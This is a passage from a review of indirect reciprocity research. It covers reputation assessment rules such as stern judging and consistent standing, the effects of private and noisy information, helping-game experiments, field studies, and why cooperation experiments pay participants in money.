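Nearly all of this work uses the donation game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, instead tested 1,048,576 combinations of assessment rules and ways of acting in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts (where each player does best by matching the other). In the best combinations, people in good standing help good partners and refuse bad ones, and observers give a good reputation to exactly those who act as the observers would. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and a rule called consistent standing fit this description.

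If mistakes are very rare, consistent standing is the only one of the eight rules that is stable in every game studied. Under this rule, a player with a bad reputation who meets another should cooperate, and regains a good reputation by doing so. Under stern judging, the two should defect against each other. A player who makes amends can therefore invade a stern-judging population in some snowdrift games, where cooperating with a defector is better than defecting too. This difference doesn't arise in the donation game, so a study limited to that game can't reveal it.

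In a group, a person's partners may include people with good reputations and people with bad ones. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a public goods game in which three players can each pay into a pot that grows by a factor R and is then shared equally among them. When R was only 1.1, all 128 stable cooperative rules required a good player to contribute if both partners were good, and to hold back if exactly one was bad. Under twelve of these rules, if too few people started with a good reputation, almost everyone ended up in bad standing and could not easily recover.

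### How one misperception spreads

The models in the previous section, from Ohtsuki and Iwasa's onward, assume that everyone agrees on who is good. In effect, one observer judges each donor and tells the whole population. If that observer makes a mistake, everyone shares it, so a donor who refuses to help the wrongly judged person doesn't look unfair to anyone.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their model, each player keeps a private list of who is good and bad and updates it based on what that player sees. One case they work out begins with a single disagreement among players who all use the same rule.

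Suppose 50 people all use stern judging and think well of one another. Ben helps somebody, but Ann mistakes it for a refusal and now considers Ben bad. Nobody makes any further mistakes, and everyone sees everything. In the next round, one of several things can happen:

- Ben acts as donor and helps someone. Ann sees him help a person she considers good, so she thinks well of him again and the disagreement is over.
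- Carla helps Ben. Everyone else approves, but Ann sees Carla helping a bad person, so she now considers Carla bad too.
- Ann acts as donor, meets Ben and refuses him. She thinks she has done the right thing, but the other 49 saw her refuse a good person, and they now consider her bad.
- Other people deal with each other, and nobody's opinion changes.

Ben has a 1 in 50 chance of clearing his name. The disagreement also has a 1 in 50 chance of spreading, because any of 48 people could take Carla's place. Recovery and spread remain equally likely at every later step. If Ann has a bad reputation, for example, people who refuse her look justified to each other, but Ann believes she is good and thinks worse of each of them. In the worst case, she considers everyone else bad and they all consider her bad. After that, nothing anyone does can change their minds, because Ann disapproves whenever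 the others help one another, and they disapprove whenever she refuses them.

This happens only once in 50 cases, so a single misperception usually dies out. But recovery takes 175 rounds on average, compared with 49 to 57 under simple standing. Under that rule, Ann doesn't blame Carla for helping Ben, so the disagreement can begin to spread only if Ann meets Ben and refuses him, which is 49 times less likely than Ben clearing his name.

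In reality people would keep making new mistakes during those 175 rounds. Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations have 50 players who see 90 per cent of other people's encounters and misread 5 per cent of what they see, which produces more than two new misperceptions per round on average. Under stern judging, opinions eventually become random. An observer approves of a donor if the donor's action matches the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Once the donor's and observer's opinions of the recipient are unrelated, they agree only half the time, so the observer's verdict on the donor is effectively random. Mistakes have a similar effect on two tit-for-tat players, but here a whole population loses track of who deserves help.

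Hilbe and colleagues then simulated competition between strategies. In each simulation, players could follow one of the leading eight rules, always help, or always refuse, and they tended to copy players who earned more. If the other player earned 1 more per round, the chance of copying was 73 per cent. Hilbe and colleagues note that genetic inheritance leads to similar results if fitness grows exponentially with payoffs. With b = 5 and c = 1, the eight rules did very differently. The table shows the three verdicts on which the rules differ, and how much of the time each rule prevailed.

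| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
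| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The four rules that fail almost completely are the ones that let a bad donor become good by refusing a bad recipient. Defectors who meet one another then gain good reputations without helping anybody. Where defectors are common, discriminators help them and so can't spread.

L8 survives half the time, but its players come to consider everyone bad and never help. Under L1 and L7, unconditional helpers can spread because nobody blames a good person for helping a bad one, and defectors then spread too. Only consistent standing withstood both unconditional helpers and defectors. But when more than 5 per cent of observations were wrong, even a population made up only of its players cooperated less than 70 per cent of the time. Rules that judge just one case differently may also displace it.

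Consistent standing thus came out best in both tests, even though Peña and colleagues assumed that everyone agrees about reputations and Hilbe and colleagues assumed that each person judges alone. One reason in both cases is that exactly one action in each situation lets a donor get or keep a good name. But consistent standing sustained full cooperation only when everyone agreed.

### Ways to restore agreement

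Being more forgiving, as generous tit-for-tat players are, does little to repair the leading eight. In the simulations of *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, players who sometimes gave a good reputation to people they would normally judge bad mostly added to the confusion, and defectors could invade. Sometimes helping people they judged bad was useful in a few cases, but it didn't lead to full cooperation.

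Observers can also withhold judgement in doubtful cases. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed the staying rule (L7 in the table), under which a donor's reputation doesn't change if the recipient is bad. Observers who disagree about whether the recipient is bad may still judge the donor differently, but if Ann considers Ben bad, she no longer thinks worse of Carla for helping him. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which treats reputation as a number on a continuous scale, also suggests that how fast a population recovers from a disagreement depends largely on how observers judge a good person who helps a bad one.

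Graded scores make a single error less important. Suppose each observed action moves a score up or down by one, and people help anyone whose score is at least zero. Someone with a score of 3 stays in good standing after three refusals, so a misread action rarely changes how others treat them. If the observer sees that person help again, the score goes back up. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that scores like these correct errors well enough to support cooperation even when people judge privately.

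Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge donors in imagined scenarios, then modelled reputation with three grades: good, neutral and bad. Helping raises a donor's reputation by one grade, and refusing lowers it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. With b = 3, c = 1 and small rates of error and mutation, the simulated population first defected, then most players helped only neutral recipients, and finally the population settled on helping everyone who wasn't bad, with cooperation rising to nearly 100 per cent. Everyone in the model sees the same reputations, so the result doesn't show that grades solve the problem of people disagreeing about someone's reputation.

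Observers can also pool several observations before they judge someone. Michel-Mata and colleagues found in 2024 that observers who do this privately can come to agree without talking to each other, provided they tolerate some bad actions. They summarised the rule as "look twice, forgive once". If observers misread 5 per cent of actions and condemn only people who seem to have refused help both times, they wrongly condemn a constant helper 0.25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent after a single observation. But they also judge a constant defector to be good 9.75 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

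The remaining approach is to bring back shared opinions, through gossip or through an institution that keeps records. This can work even if some of the opinions are wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' model, one observer in each group judges a donor and tells the rest of the group. Suppose there is a single group, 2 per cent of attempts to help fail, and 2 per cent of the observers' judgements are wrong. Discriminators can then resist defectors in an ordinary donation game as long as b is at least 1.063 times c. Without errors, b would only have to exceed c.

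Jiang and colleagues focused on payoffs that change with people's behavior. In their model, widespread defection depletes a common resource, and as it runs out, cooperating becomes the better choice for each individual. This helps discriminators get started among defectors, and the outcome no longer depends on how many discriminators there were initially. They found that strict rules sustained cooperation under these conditions, while lenient ones did well only when the resource was scarce and did not change.

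Hilbe and colleagues point out that even when everyone can see the same information, as on many online platforms, people may weigh the evidence differently and so disagree about someone's reputation. Gossip has the additional problem that people can lie, for example to improve their own reputation or damage a competitor's. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, cite a model in which cooperation collapsed once players could lie for their own advantage. Schmid and colleagues cite two simulation studies in which false gossip narrowed the conditions for indirect reciprocity but didn't make cooperation impossible. The simulated players tended to ignore information from others when it became unreliable.

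## What people do in reputation experiments

Theorists can assume that everyone follows the same assessment rule, but experimenters have to find out which rule people follow, if any. They show participants how a stranger has treated others, let them choose whether to help that stranger, and pay everyone according to the outcome.

### The helping game

Most of these experiments use a version of the donation game called the helping game. About ten people sit at separate computers. In each round, the software pairs them at random and makes one person in each pair the donor, who can pay to help the recipient or keep the money. Before choosing, the donor sees how often the recipient gave and refused in earlier turns as donor. Participants don't know who their partners are, so donors can only get a return for giving through their record.

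*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first experiment of this kind, with 79 Swiss students in eight groups. Each student played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as recipient. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score (gifts minus refusals) than those who got nothing.

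In *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a team at Middlesex University in London repeated the experiment with 60 participants. Giving cost 50 pence and brought the recipient £2, and scores could run from −5 to +5. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 above the average for their group and round, and those who got nothing had scores 0.46 below it. The difference was significant (p = 0.015) among participants who gave at least once and refused at least once. In a second analysis, the effect disappeared when the team included the 11 people who always gave or always refused. The result is fragile on its own, but the team also counted nine earlier experiments with the same basic design, and all of them confirmed the main finding.

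In the London experiment, the more often people gave, the less they earned (a correlation of −0.52). Much of this was luck, because the computer assigned the roles at random, and people who were donors more often had more chances to give and fewer to receive. A participant's final image score, which depends less on the number of turns, had no significant relationship with earnings. The game lasted only 12 rounds, which left little time for a good record to bring in money.

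### Rewarding others and protecting one's own record

When a donor helps someone with a good score, the donor may be rewarding that person or improving their own score. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives with 80 students in Zurich. Each student played 80 rounds and had a public score, which donors could see, in only half of them. In the other half the score was private, so helping could not improve the student's reputation. Helping cost 6 points and brought the recipient 15. These are the shares of donors who helped:

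| | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score is public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score is private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when others could see their record. Donors with private scores still helped, and did so more often the better the recipient's public score was. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity, because these donors had no reputation to gain. The 32 per cent in the last cell can't be a response to reputation, because neither player's record was visible. Some of it may be generosity and some may be confusion, like that of the people who kept cooperating with a computer that would never cooperate again.

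Students managed their scores carefully when the scores were public. A score counted the gifts in a donor's last five decisions. Given how often others helped people with each score, a public score of 4 was the most profitable, earning 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a score of 5 and nothing for a score of 0. The most common score was 4 when scores were public and 0 when they were private. Donors with public scores helped more often when their score fell below 4 and less often when it rose above it. Twenty of the 80 students never helped while their score was private but helped several times while it was public.

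The students who did best helped at least twice as often when they had a public score and paid no clear attention to the recipient's score. They earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Students who rewarded good recipients and responded little to having a public score earned only 0.69 times the average. If earnings determined which types became more common, the first type would drive out the rest, and cooperation would eventually collapse. Theorists had predicted this weakness of image scoring, and Engelmann and Fischbacher found people who could exploit it.

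The ranking can change if donors can also punish. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, had 140 participants play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors could help, do nothing, or "hurt" the recipient at a cost of 50 units. In some groups hurting took 250 units from the recipient, and in others it was only symbolic. Ule and colleagues sorted participants by strategy and calculated what each type earned per round, in units of the experimental currency:

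| Type of participant | Hurting is symbolic | Hurting takes 250 units |
|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Helps only to repair their own record | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Rewards people who helped | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Rewards people who helped, and excuses justified refusals | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Always helps | 4.8 | 7.5 |

When hurting had real consequences, donors chose it in only 3.4 per cent of decisions, but in 12.8 per cent when they faced someone who never helped. That removed most of the advantage of never helping. The differences between types are uncertain because there were only 14 groups. Even so, rare punishment seems able to reduce that advantage in a way that withholding help could not. The punishers earned little, so it is unclear why anyone would keep punishing.

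### Does it matter whom someone refused?

Simple standing excuses people who refuse someone with a bad reputation, but donors can apply it only if they have second-order information.

In 2001, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people follow standing or image scoring. Each of their 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a seventh who was secretly instructed always to refuse help. Participants who refused to help this seventh player had a good excuse, which later donors would accept if they followed standing but ignore if they followed image scoring. According to Milinski's review, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, later donors withheld help from these participants almost as often as image scoring predicted. The participants also seemed to expect this, because they made up for refusing the seventh player by refusing others less often.

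Twelve groups saw on screen both the recipient's past choices and those of the people the recipient had faced, while 11 groups saw only the recipient's own choices. This made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks that is probably because all the players had already watched every earlier interaction. Both sets of groups therefore had second-order information, and the comparison shows only that displaying it again had little effect. The way donors treated justified refusals is better evidence that people didn't use second-order information.

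Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, got a different answer from 192 students who played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. The donor could keep a sum of money, 25 cents for some students and 75 cents for others, or give it up so that the recipient got $1.25. Depending on their group, donors saw nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last choice, or both that choice and the last choice of the partner it affected.

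When giving cost 75 cents, students gave more in both sessions with second-order information than in either session with first-order information, and more in both of those than in either session with no information. At 25 cents, they again gave most with second-order information, but first-order information did not clearly increase giving. Even without any information, students gave 75 per cent of the time at the low cost, compared with 19 per cent at the high cost.

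With second-order information, the share of donors who gave depended on the recipient's last choice as follows:

| The recipient's last choice | Giving costs 25 cents | Giving costs 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |

The order is the same in both columns, but none of the differences between justified and unjustified choices is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The difference between the last two rows, which matters most for standing, is especially weak when giving is expensive. Second-order information raised giving mainly because donors were more generous to people who had given. Milinski's review describes these results as similar to his own, but Bolton and colleagues concluded that second-order information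 promotes cooperation at either cost.

They also found that givers recovered most of what they spent. Each extra gift lowered a participant's total earnings by about 9 cents on average, but would have cost about 50 cents if nobody had rewarded it.

In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) let people choose whether to learn more about the person they could help. In groups of ten, 160 participants played 100 rounds in which helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three choices. In six groups, they could click on one of those choices for free to see the record the recipient had seen when making that choice. In another six groups the click cost 5 points, or less than 2 cents, and in the remaining four it wasn't possible.

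Donors asked mostly about refusals, which made up 62.5 per cent of requests when asking was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost 5 points. They asked most about people with mixed records, whose first-order information was inconclusive. Swakman and colleagues estimated that the odds of a donor helping were about 16 times as high if the recipient had refused someone who never gave as if the recipient had refused someone who always gave. When donors asked about a gift, the odds were less than three times as high if it had gone to someone who always gave as if it had gone to someone who never gave.

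This reverses the pattern in Bolton and colleagues' data, where context mattered more for gifts than for refusals. The reversal may be partly because people could choose what to look up, since those who ask why someone refused are presumably ready to forgive the refusal. Average helping was 60 per cent when information was free, 51 per cent when it cost 5 points and 48 per cent when there was none, but these differences were not significant.

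Swakman and colleagues also tried to identify each person's strategy. The most common type responded only to what the recipient had done. A substantial minority also used second-order information, and all but one of them reacted to the context of refusals. Ule and colleagues, who sold second-order information for a small price, likewise found that about twice as many people relied on the recipient's own record alone as also considered its context.

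### Why the evidence on second-order information is mixed

Participants in these experiments had to do very different amounts of work. Bolton and colleagues' donors saw two choices side by side. Swakman and colleagues' donors had to click to read another record, and did so less often when it cost money, even if only a fraction of the cost of helping. In the 2001 experiment, participants had to keep track of six other people for 16 rounds while making their own decisions.

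Judging people by standing also requires more information than it first appears to. To know whether a refusal was justified, a donor needs to know whether the person refused help was in good standing, which can depend on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on back through earlier interactions. Milinski points out that one missing link can make the judgement impossible. Missing information matters less for image scoring, because someone with a score of +15 still has a good score if a few interactions go unseen. People who judge others only by their actions may therefore be using a rule that works well enough with the information they usually have.

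Some experiments measure opinions, and others measure paid decisions. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Wakaba Tateishi and Hirotaka Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in 16 imaginary situations on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers suspected that people save effort by using second-order information mainly within their own group. To create groups, they had participants choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and told them they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group.

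Participants rated a donor who refused a good recipient 16 points lower than one who refused a bad recipient. They rated a donor who helped a good recipient 4 points higher than one who helped a bad recipient. Group membership mattered only for donors who had helped. The effect of the recipient's reputation on how these donors were rated was 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the rater's own group than when both belonged to the other group. People therefore used second-order information, meaning the recipient's reputation, to judge outsiders too, contrary to the idea that they reserve it for their own group.

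Rating a donor cost participants no money, and they had to answer questions about each situation correctly first, so they could hardly overlook the recipient's reputation. When Tateishi and Imada also asked whether participants would give money to the same donors, the answers contradicted the ratings. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation and suggest repeating the test with real money. Until someone does, the 16-point difference is evidence of what people say is good conduct, but only weak evidence of whom they would pay to help.

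### Reputation outside the laboratory

A reputation earned in one setting can be useful in another. In an experiment that Milinski describes, groups of six alternated between a public goods game, in which players could pay into a common pot, and the helping game. Players who hadn't paid into the pot got help less often in the next helping round, and contributions stayed high. When the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, contributions collapsed. In a later version, players used two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over to the helping game, and they contributed much more under that one.

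Erez Yoeli and colleagues tested a similar effect outside the laboratory in a 2013 study. They invited about 2,400 residents in California to join a programme that let the electricity company turn down their air conditioners when demand threatened to cause a blackout. Avoiding a blackout benefits everybody, including people who don't join. The sign-up sheets hung in shared areas of the residents' housing. On some sheets people wrote their names and flat numbers. On others they wrote only a code, so that neighbours couldn't tell who had joined.

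Putting names on the sheet tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of the $25 payment the company had previously offered. The effect was larger among owners than among renters, who can expect to move sooner and so have less reason to care what their neighbours think. Effects this large are not typical, and the meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* found that being observed has only a small positive effect on average.

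Bshary and Raihani object that concern for reputation is not the same as indirect reciprocity. They direct this criticism at "one key paper" that claimed to demonstrate indirect reciprocity in the real world, and it applies to the energy trial. Yoeli and colleagues recorded who joined, but not whether neighbours then did favours for those who had. Indirect reciprocity requires both, because a good reputation brings the kind of return the theory describes only if others give something up to reward it.

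van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, looked for the part that was missing. They used an international website with 5.5 million members, who provide one another with a free service when they travel. Providing it costs the provider something, and travellers don't pay. Van Apeldoorn and Schram created several traveller profiles that differed in whether other members had left references for providing the service, and sent 189 requests to members around the world.

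Members accepted 28.1 per cent of requests from travellers who had provided the service before and 12.9 per cent of those from travellers who hadn't. The pattern held for Dutch women, Dutch men and Israeli men, but not for Israeli women, although each of these comparisons used at most 60 requests. Members who had often received the service themselves were no more likely to accept.

These members did give up something to help someone who had helped others, but the experiment doesn't show why. Van Apeldoorn and Schram acknowledge that members may have trusted an experienced provider more. A record of helping strangers could make a traveller seem safer to deal with, so members may have chosen that traveller to protect themselves rather than to reward past help.

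### Rewarding past help or choosing a future partner

Bshary and Raihani propose another explanation for why people favour those with a good record. Helpful people make good partners, so others benefit from approaching them, helping them first and starting a relationship in which both sides gain. On this account, the return comes from the person who received the help, and people use reputation only to decide whom to approach. There is ample evidence that humans and other animals choose partners in this way.

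Most helping games rule out lasting partnerships, yet participants still favour people with good scores. Bshary and Raihani suggest that participants may bring habits from outside the laboratory, where the benefit of one lasting partnership can outweigh the cost of many small gifts that lead nowhere. A tendency to be nice to helpful strangers could therefore be beneficial on average, even if it brings nothing in a given encounter. Bshary and Raihani also note that participants can usually act on their approval of someone only by giving money, whereas in everyday life they might start a conversation or suggest working together.

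Games in small communities show the kind of pattern that partner choice would produce. In a study published in 2012, Coren Apicella and colleagues gave adults in 17 camps of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, sticks of honey to keep or contribute to their camp. They also asked the adults whom they would like to live with and to whom they would give honey as a gift. People tended to name others who contributed similar amounts, and contributions varied more between camps, and less within them, than chance would produce. Generous people may have sought one another out, or people who lived together may have grown alike. A single set of games can't distinguish these explanations, and neither requires third parties to reward anyone.

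In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, donors whose own scores were hidden from others couldn't build a reputation by giving, and they couldn't identify their partners. They still favoured people with good scores. This rules out a deliberate plan to build a reputation or gain a partner, but not a habit that evolved or developed because it brings partners elsewhere.

A better test would separate recipients' past generosity from their future usefulness to the donor. Donors could see two recipients with identical records of helping, one of whom still has many turns as donor and can choose whom to play with, while the other will only receive from now on. Donors who want to reward past conduct would have no reason to distinguish between them, but donors looking for a partner should favour the first. The donor's own score would have to stay private, as in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment,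 so that donors couldn't help just to improve their reputation. The experimenters could also vary whether the recipient learns who helped, since a gift can start a relationship only if the recipient knows who gave it.

Even if donors treated the two recipients alike, the habit could have originated in partner choice, because people may respond to a good record without calculating what its owner can offer. Field experiments would help because they can lead to real relationships. On the travel website, researchers could compare travellers with the same history of providing the service, some of whom say they can still provide it and others that they no longer can. Their records would be equally reassuring, so trust should matter less than in the original experiment, and a preference for those who can still provide the service would point to partner choice.

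Researchers could extend the energy trial in a similar way by publishing a random selection of names from the residents who had agreed to let their neighbours know they had joined. They could then count the favours that listed and unlisted residents received. If the listed residents got more help, this would be the evidence of rewards that Bshary and Raihani found missing. Help from people who would never deal with them again would support indirect reciprocity, while help that led to regular exchanges between the same two neighbours would support partner choice.

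## Why experimenters pay in money

The first prisoner's dilemma experiment, the hundred-round game that Flood and Dresher ran at RAND in January 1950, paid its two players in pennies. Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners’ Dilemma* names the players as the economist Armen Alchian and his RAND colleague John Williams. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, shown here in cents with Alchian's first:

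| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

The game favoured Williams, who earned twice as much as Alchian whenever both cooperated. If both had defected in all hundred rounds, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, only Williams cooperated in 18, and only Alchian cooperated in 8.

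Williams tried to cooperate first, and according to Econlib (2013), Alchian was slow to respond. Both wrote comments as they played. Alchian was unhappy about earning less than Williams and defected regularly, and Williams retaliated in the next round and called him "a shady character". They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

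Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against Nash equilibrium. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. He also printed John Nash's objection that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each move can respond to earlier ones. Nash described the strategy now called grim trigger and noted that it is very nearly an equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and exactly one if the end is uncertain. (With these payoffs, the continuation probability must be at least 2/3 to keep Williams from defecting.) To test the one-shot prediction, he suggested changing opponents every round and telling players nothing about the others' choices until the end. He also found it striking how inefficiently the two players had collected their rewards.

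Part of the inefficiency came from Alchian's annoyance at earning less than Williams, which the payoffs in cents didn't include. Defecting on a cooperator gained him only half a cent, so even a mild dislike of falling behind could have mattered more to him than the money. Later experimenters tried to make money matter more and other motives less.

### Inducing a value

Roth traces the custom of paying participants according to their decisions partly to a dispute about hypothetical choices. In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked people to choose between imaginary bundles of hats, shoes and coats. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that such answers are worthless, because people can't know how they would react to a real choice. By the end of the 1950s, economists were increasingly paying participants this way.

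The economist Vernon Smith explained why experimenters pay participants in money with induced value theory, which he introduced in *Experimental economics* (1976) and extended in 1982. An experimenter can't observe how much participants value a hat, but can decide how much they value an otherwise worthless token by promising to buy it back at a set price.

Suppose the experimenter will pay a participant 5 euros for her first token, 3 for her second and 1 for her third. If tokens cost 2 euros each on the experimental market, she earns the most by buying two. That is her best choice whether she is rich or poor, as long as she prefers more money to less. If action a earns M(a) and u is her utility from money, the action with the highest M(a) also has the highest u(M(a)) for any increasing u. The experimenter therefore knows her demand for tokens knowing only that u is increasing. Similarly,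 if two people care only about their own earnings, a prisoner's dilemma in euros is also a prisoner's dilemma in utility.

Healy's course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list five conditions from Smith's work. The first is nonsatiation, meaning that participants always want more of the reward. Money meets this condition better than most goods do. Roth describes an experiment in which MacCrimmon and Toda paid people partly in French pastries that they had to eat in the laboratory. A participant who has had enough pastries will not work for another.

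The thresholds for cooperation in repeated games also hold only if participants are risk neutral. If a participant's utility from each round is the square root of the euros earned, payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 count as 2.24, 1.73 and 1, and the grim-trigger threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.41. Crawford (2002), in *Economics 207, Experimental Economics*, mentions a remedy called the binary lottery procedure, in which points are chances to win a fixed prize. For example, 60 points might give a 60 per cent chance of winning 20 euros. Because there are only two possible outcomes, each extra point adds the same amount to expected utility, whatever the person's attitude to risk. The remedy works only for people who maximise expected utility, and Roth notes that Maurice Allais found a common pattern of choices in 1953 that violates expected utility theory.

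Earnings must also depend on choices in a way that participants understand, which Smith called saliency. A fee for turning up lacks saliency because everybody gets it. Roth and Murnighan (1978) offered a prize to the best player, which depended on choices but rewarded outscoring everyone else instead of earning points. Payments also lack saliency when participants misunderstand how they work, and Messé (1971) found that instructions designed to improve understanding raised cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

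Under the third condition, dominance, the money must outweigh whatever else participants care about, such as boredom or the effort of thinking. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, describes market experiments that paid traders 5 cents per trade, on top of their profits, to make up for the trouble of trading. A large total payment isn't enough if a poor choice earns almost as much as the best one. In 1960, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker suspected this was why some of their bargaining pairs settled on quantities near the most profitable one rather than on it. When they made the nearby quantities less profitable, the pairs' choices varied much less.

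The fourth condition is privacy. If participants know only their own payoffs, they can't try to equalise earnings or outdo one another. Siegel and Fouraker found that pairs chose equal profits more often when they could see each other's payoff tables.

Cooperation experiments usually break the privacy condition on purpose by showing players each other's payoffs. A player who sees only their own payoffs can't tell whether cooperating helps the partner or whether the partner is tempted to defect, and reciprocity depends on knowing both. Healy remarks that Smith was mainly concerned with market experiments, where participants need to know only the prices and their own profits. In a prisoner's dilemma, only dominance can keep feelings about the partner's earnings from affecting choices, which means the payoffs must be large enough to outweigh those feelings. The 1950 game paid only pennies, which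 was too little.

The last condition, parallelism, is that laboratory results hold outside the laboratory under similar conditions. Healy notes that an experiment doesn't need parallelism if its only aim is to test a theory. Smith advised people who call an experiment unrealistic to check whether the missing feature is part of the theory being tested. If it isn't, the complaint applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. By this standard, critics of reciprocity experiments have a point, because the evolutionary theory is about fitness and the experiments leave it out.

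### Why fitness can't be the payment

An experimenter can pay a participant 12 euros at the end of an hour, but can't give them a set increase in their expected number of descendants. Fitness depends on survival and reproduction over a whole lifetime, and even a person's number of children is only a rough measure of it, because those children may not have children of their own. Fitness is also relative to the rest of the population. Couples who have two surviving children keep pace with others in a stable population but fall behind in a growing one. To specify the fitness value of an outcome, a payoff table for two players would therefore also have to specify what everyone else does.

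Measuring the effect on fitness afterwards is no easier. Suppose an experiment raised participants' expected number of children by 0.01, or one extra child per hundred people. If the number of children per person has a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also have to wait decades for the result. Earning 20 euros instead of 10 in an afternoon very probably has a far smaller effect.

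Even if researchers could set such payoffs, doing so would be wrong. In a donation game played for fitness, every act of cooperation would have to lower the cooperator's chances of surviving or having children, and every defection would deny the partner an improvement in those chances. Harrison and El Mouden (2011) state in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour* that researchers cannot ask participants to incur fitness losses. Experimenters therefore use money as a substitute for the theory's payoffs.

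### What money makes possible

Paying in money lets an experimenter set b and c exactly and change one payoff at a time. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Each participant played once. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent with the lowest payoff to 60 per cent with the highest. Researchers couldn't run this test with fitness, because they can't raise the reproductive value of mutual cooperation while keeping everything else the same.

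Exact payoffs also let other researchers repeat an experiment. Smith argues that repetition lets economists rule out that a result depends on one researcher or group of participants. When a London team repeated Wedekind and Milinski's helping game, they could report that they had raised the benefit from twice the cost to four times the cost, even though they paid in pounds and the original team had paid in francs.

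Dal Bó and Fréchette could pool results from different papers by expressing gains and losses as multiples of R − P, which removes differences in currency and payment size. This assumes that multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how people play.

### Cents, dollars and larger stakes

Furlong and Opfer (2009) challenged that assumption in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*. In one of their studies, cooperation rose from less than 10 per cent to about 30 per cent when the payoffs were stated in cents instead of dollars, so that the reward for mutual cooperation was 300 cents rather than 3 dollars. They argued that people perceive numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. With a reward of 3 dollars and a temptation to defect of 5 dollars, log 3 is 68 per cent of log 5, while log 300 is 92 per cent of log 500, so the reward looks closer to the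 temptation when the payoffs are in cents.

The players in Furlong and Opfer's study earned only pretend money over 80 rounds, against opponents who played tit-for-tat. Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, used the usual methods of economics to test whether larger numbers increase cooperation. Their 114 participants played many repeated games with one another at δ = 0.75. The exchange rate for the larger numbers was a hundred times lower, so 3 points and 300 points were both worth 10.5 cents. Participants cooperated 65 per cent of the time with the small numbers and 58 per cent with the large ones. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Furlong and Opfer's result.

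Kagel and Schley then repeated the original procedure, using the same software. They paid about half the participants and gave the others only pretend money.

| Cooperation over 80 rounds | Payoffs in dollars | Payoffs in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 47 paid participants | 56% | 64% |
| 52 unpaid participants | 33% | 42% |

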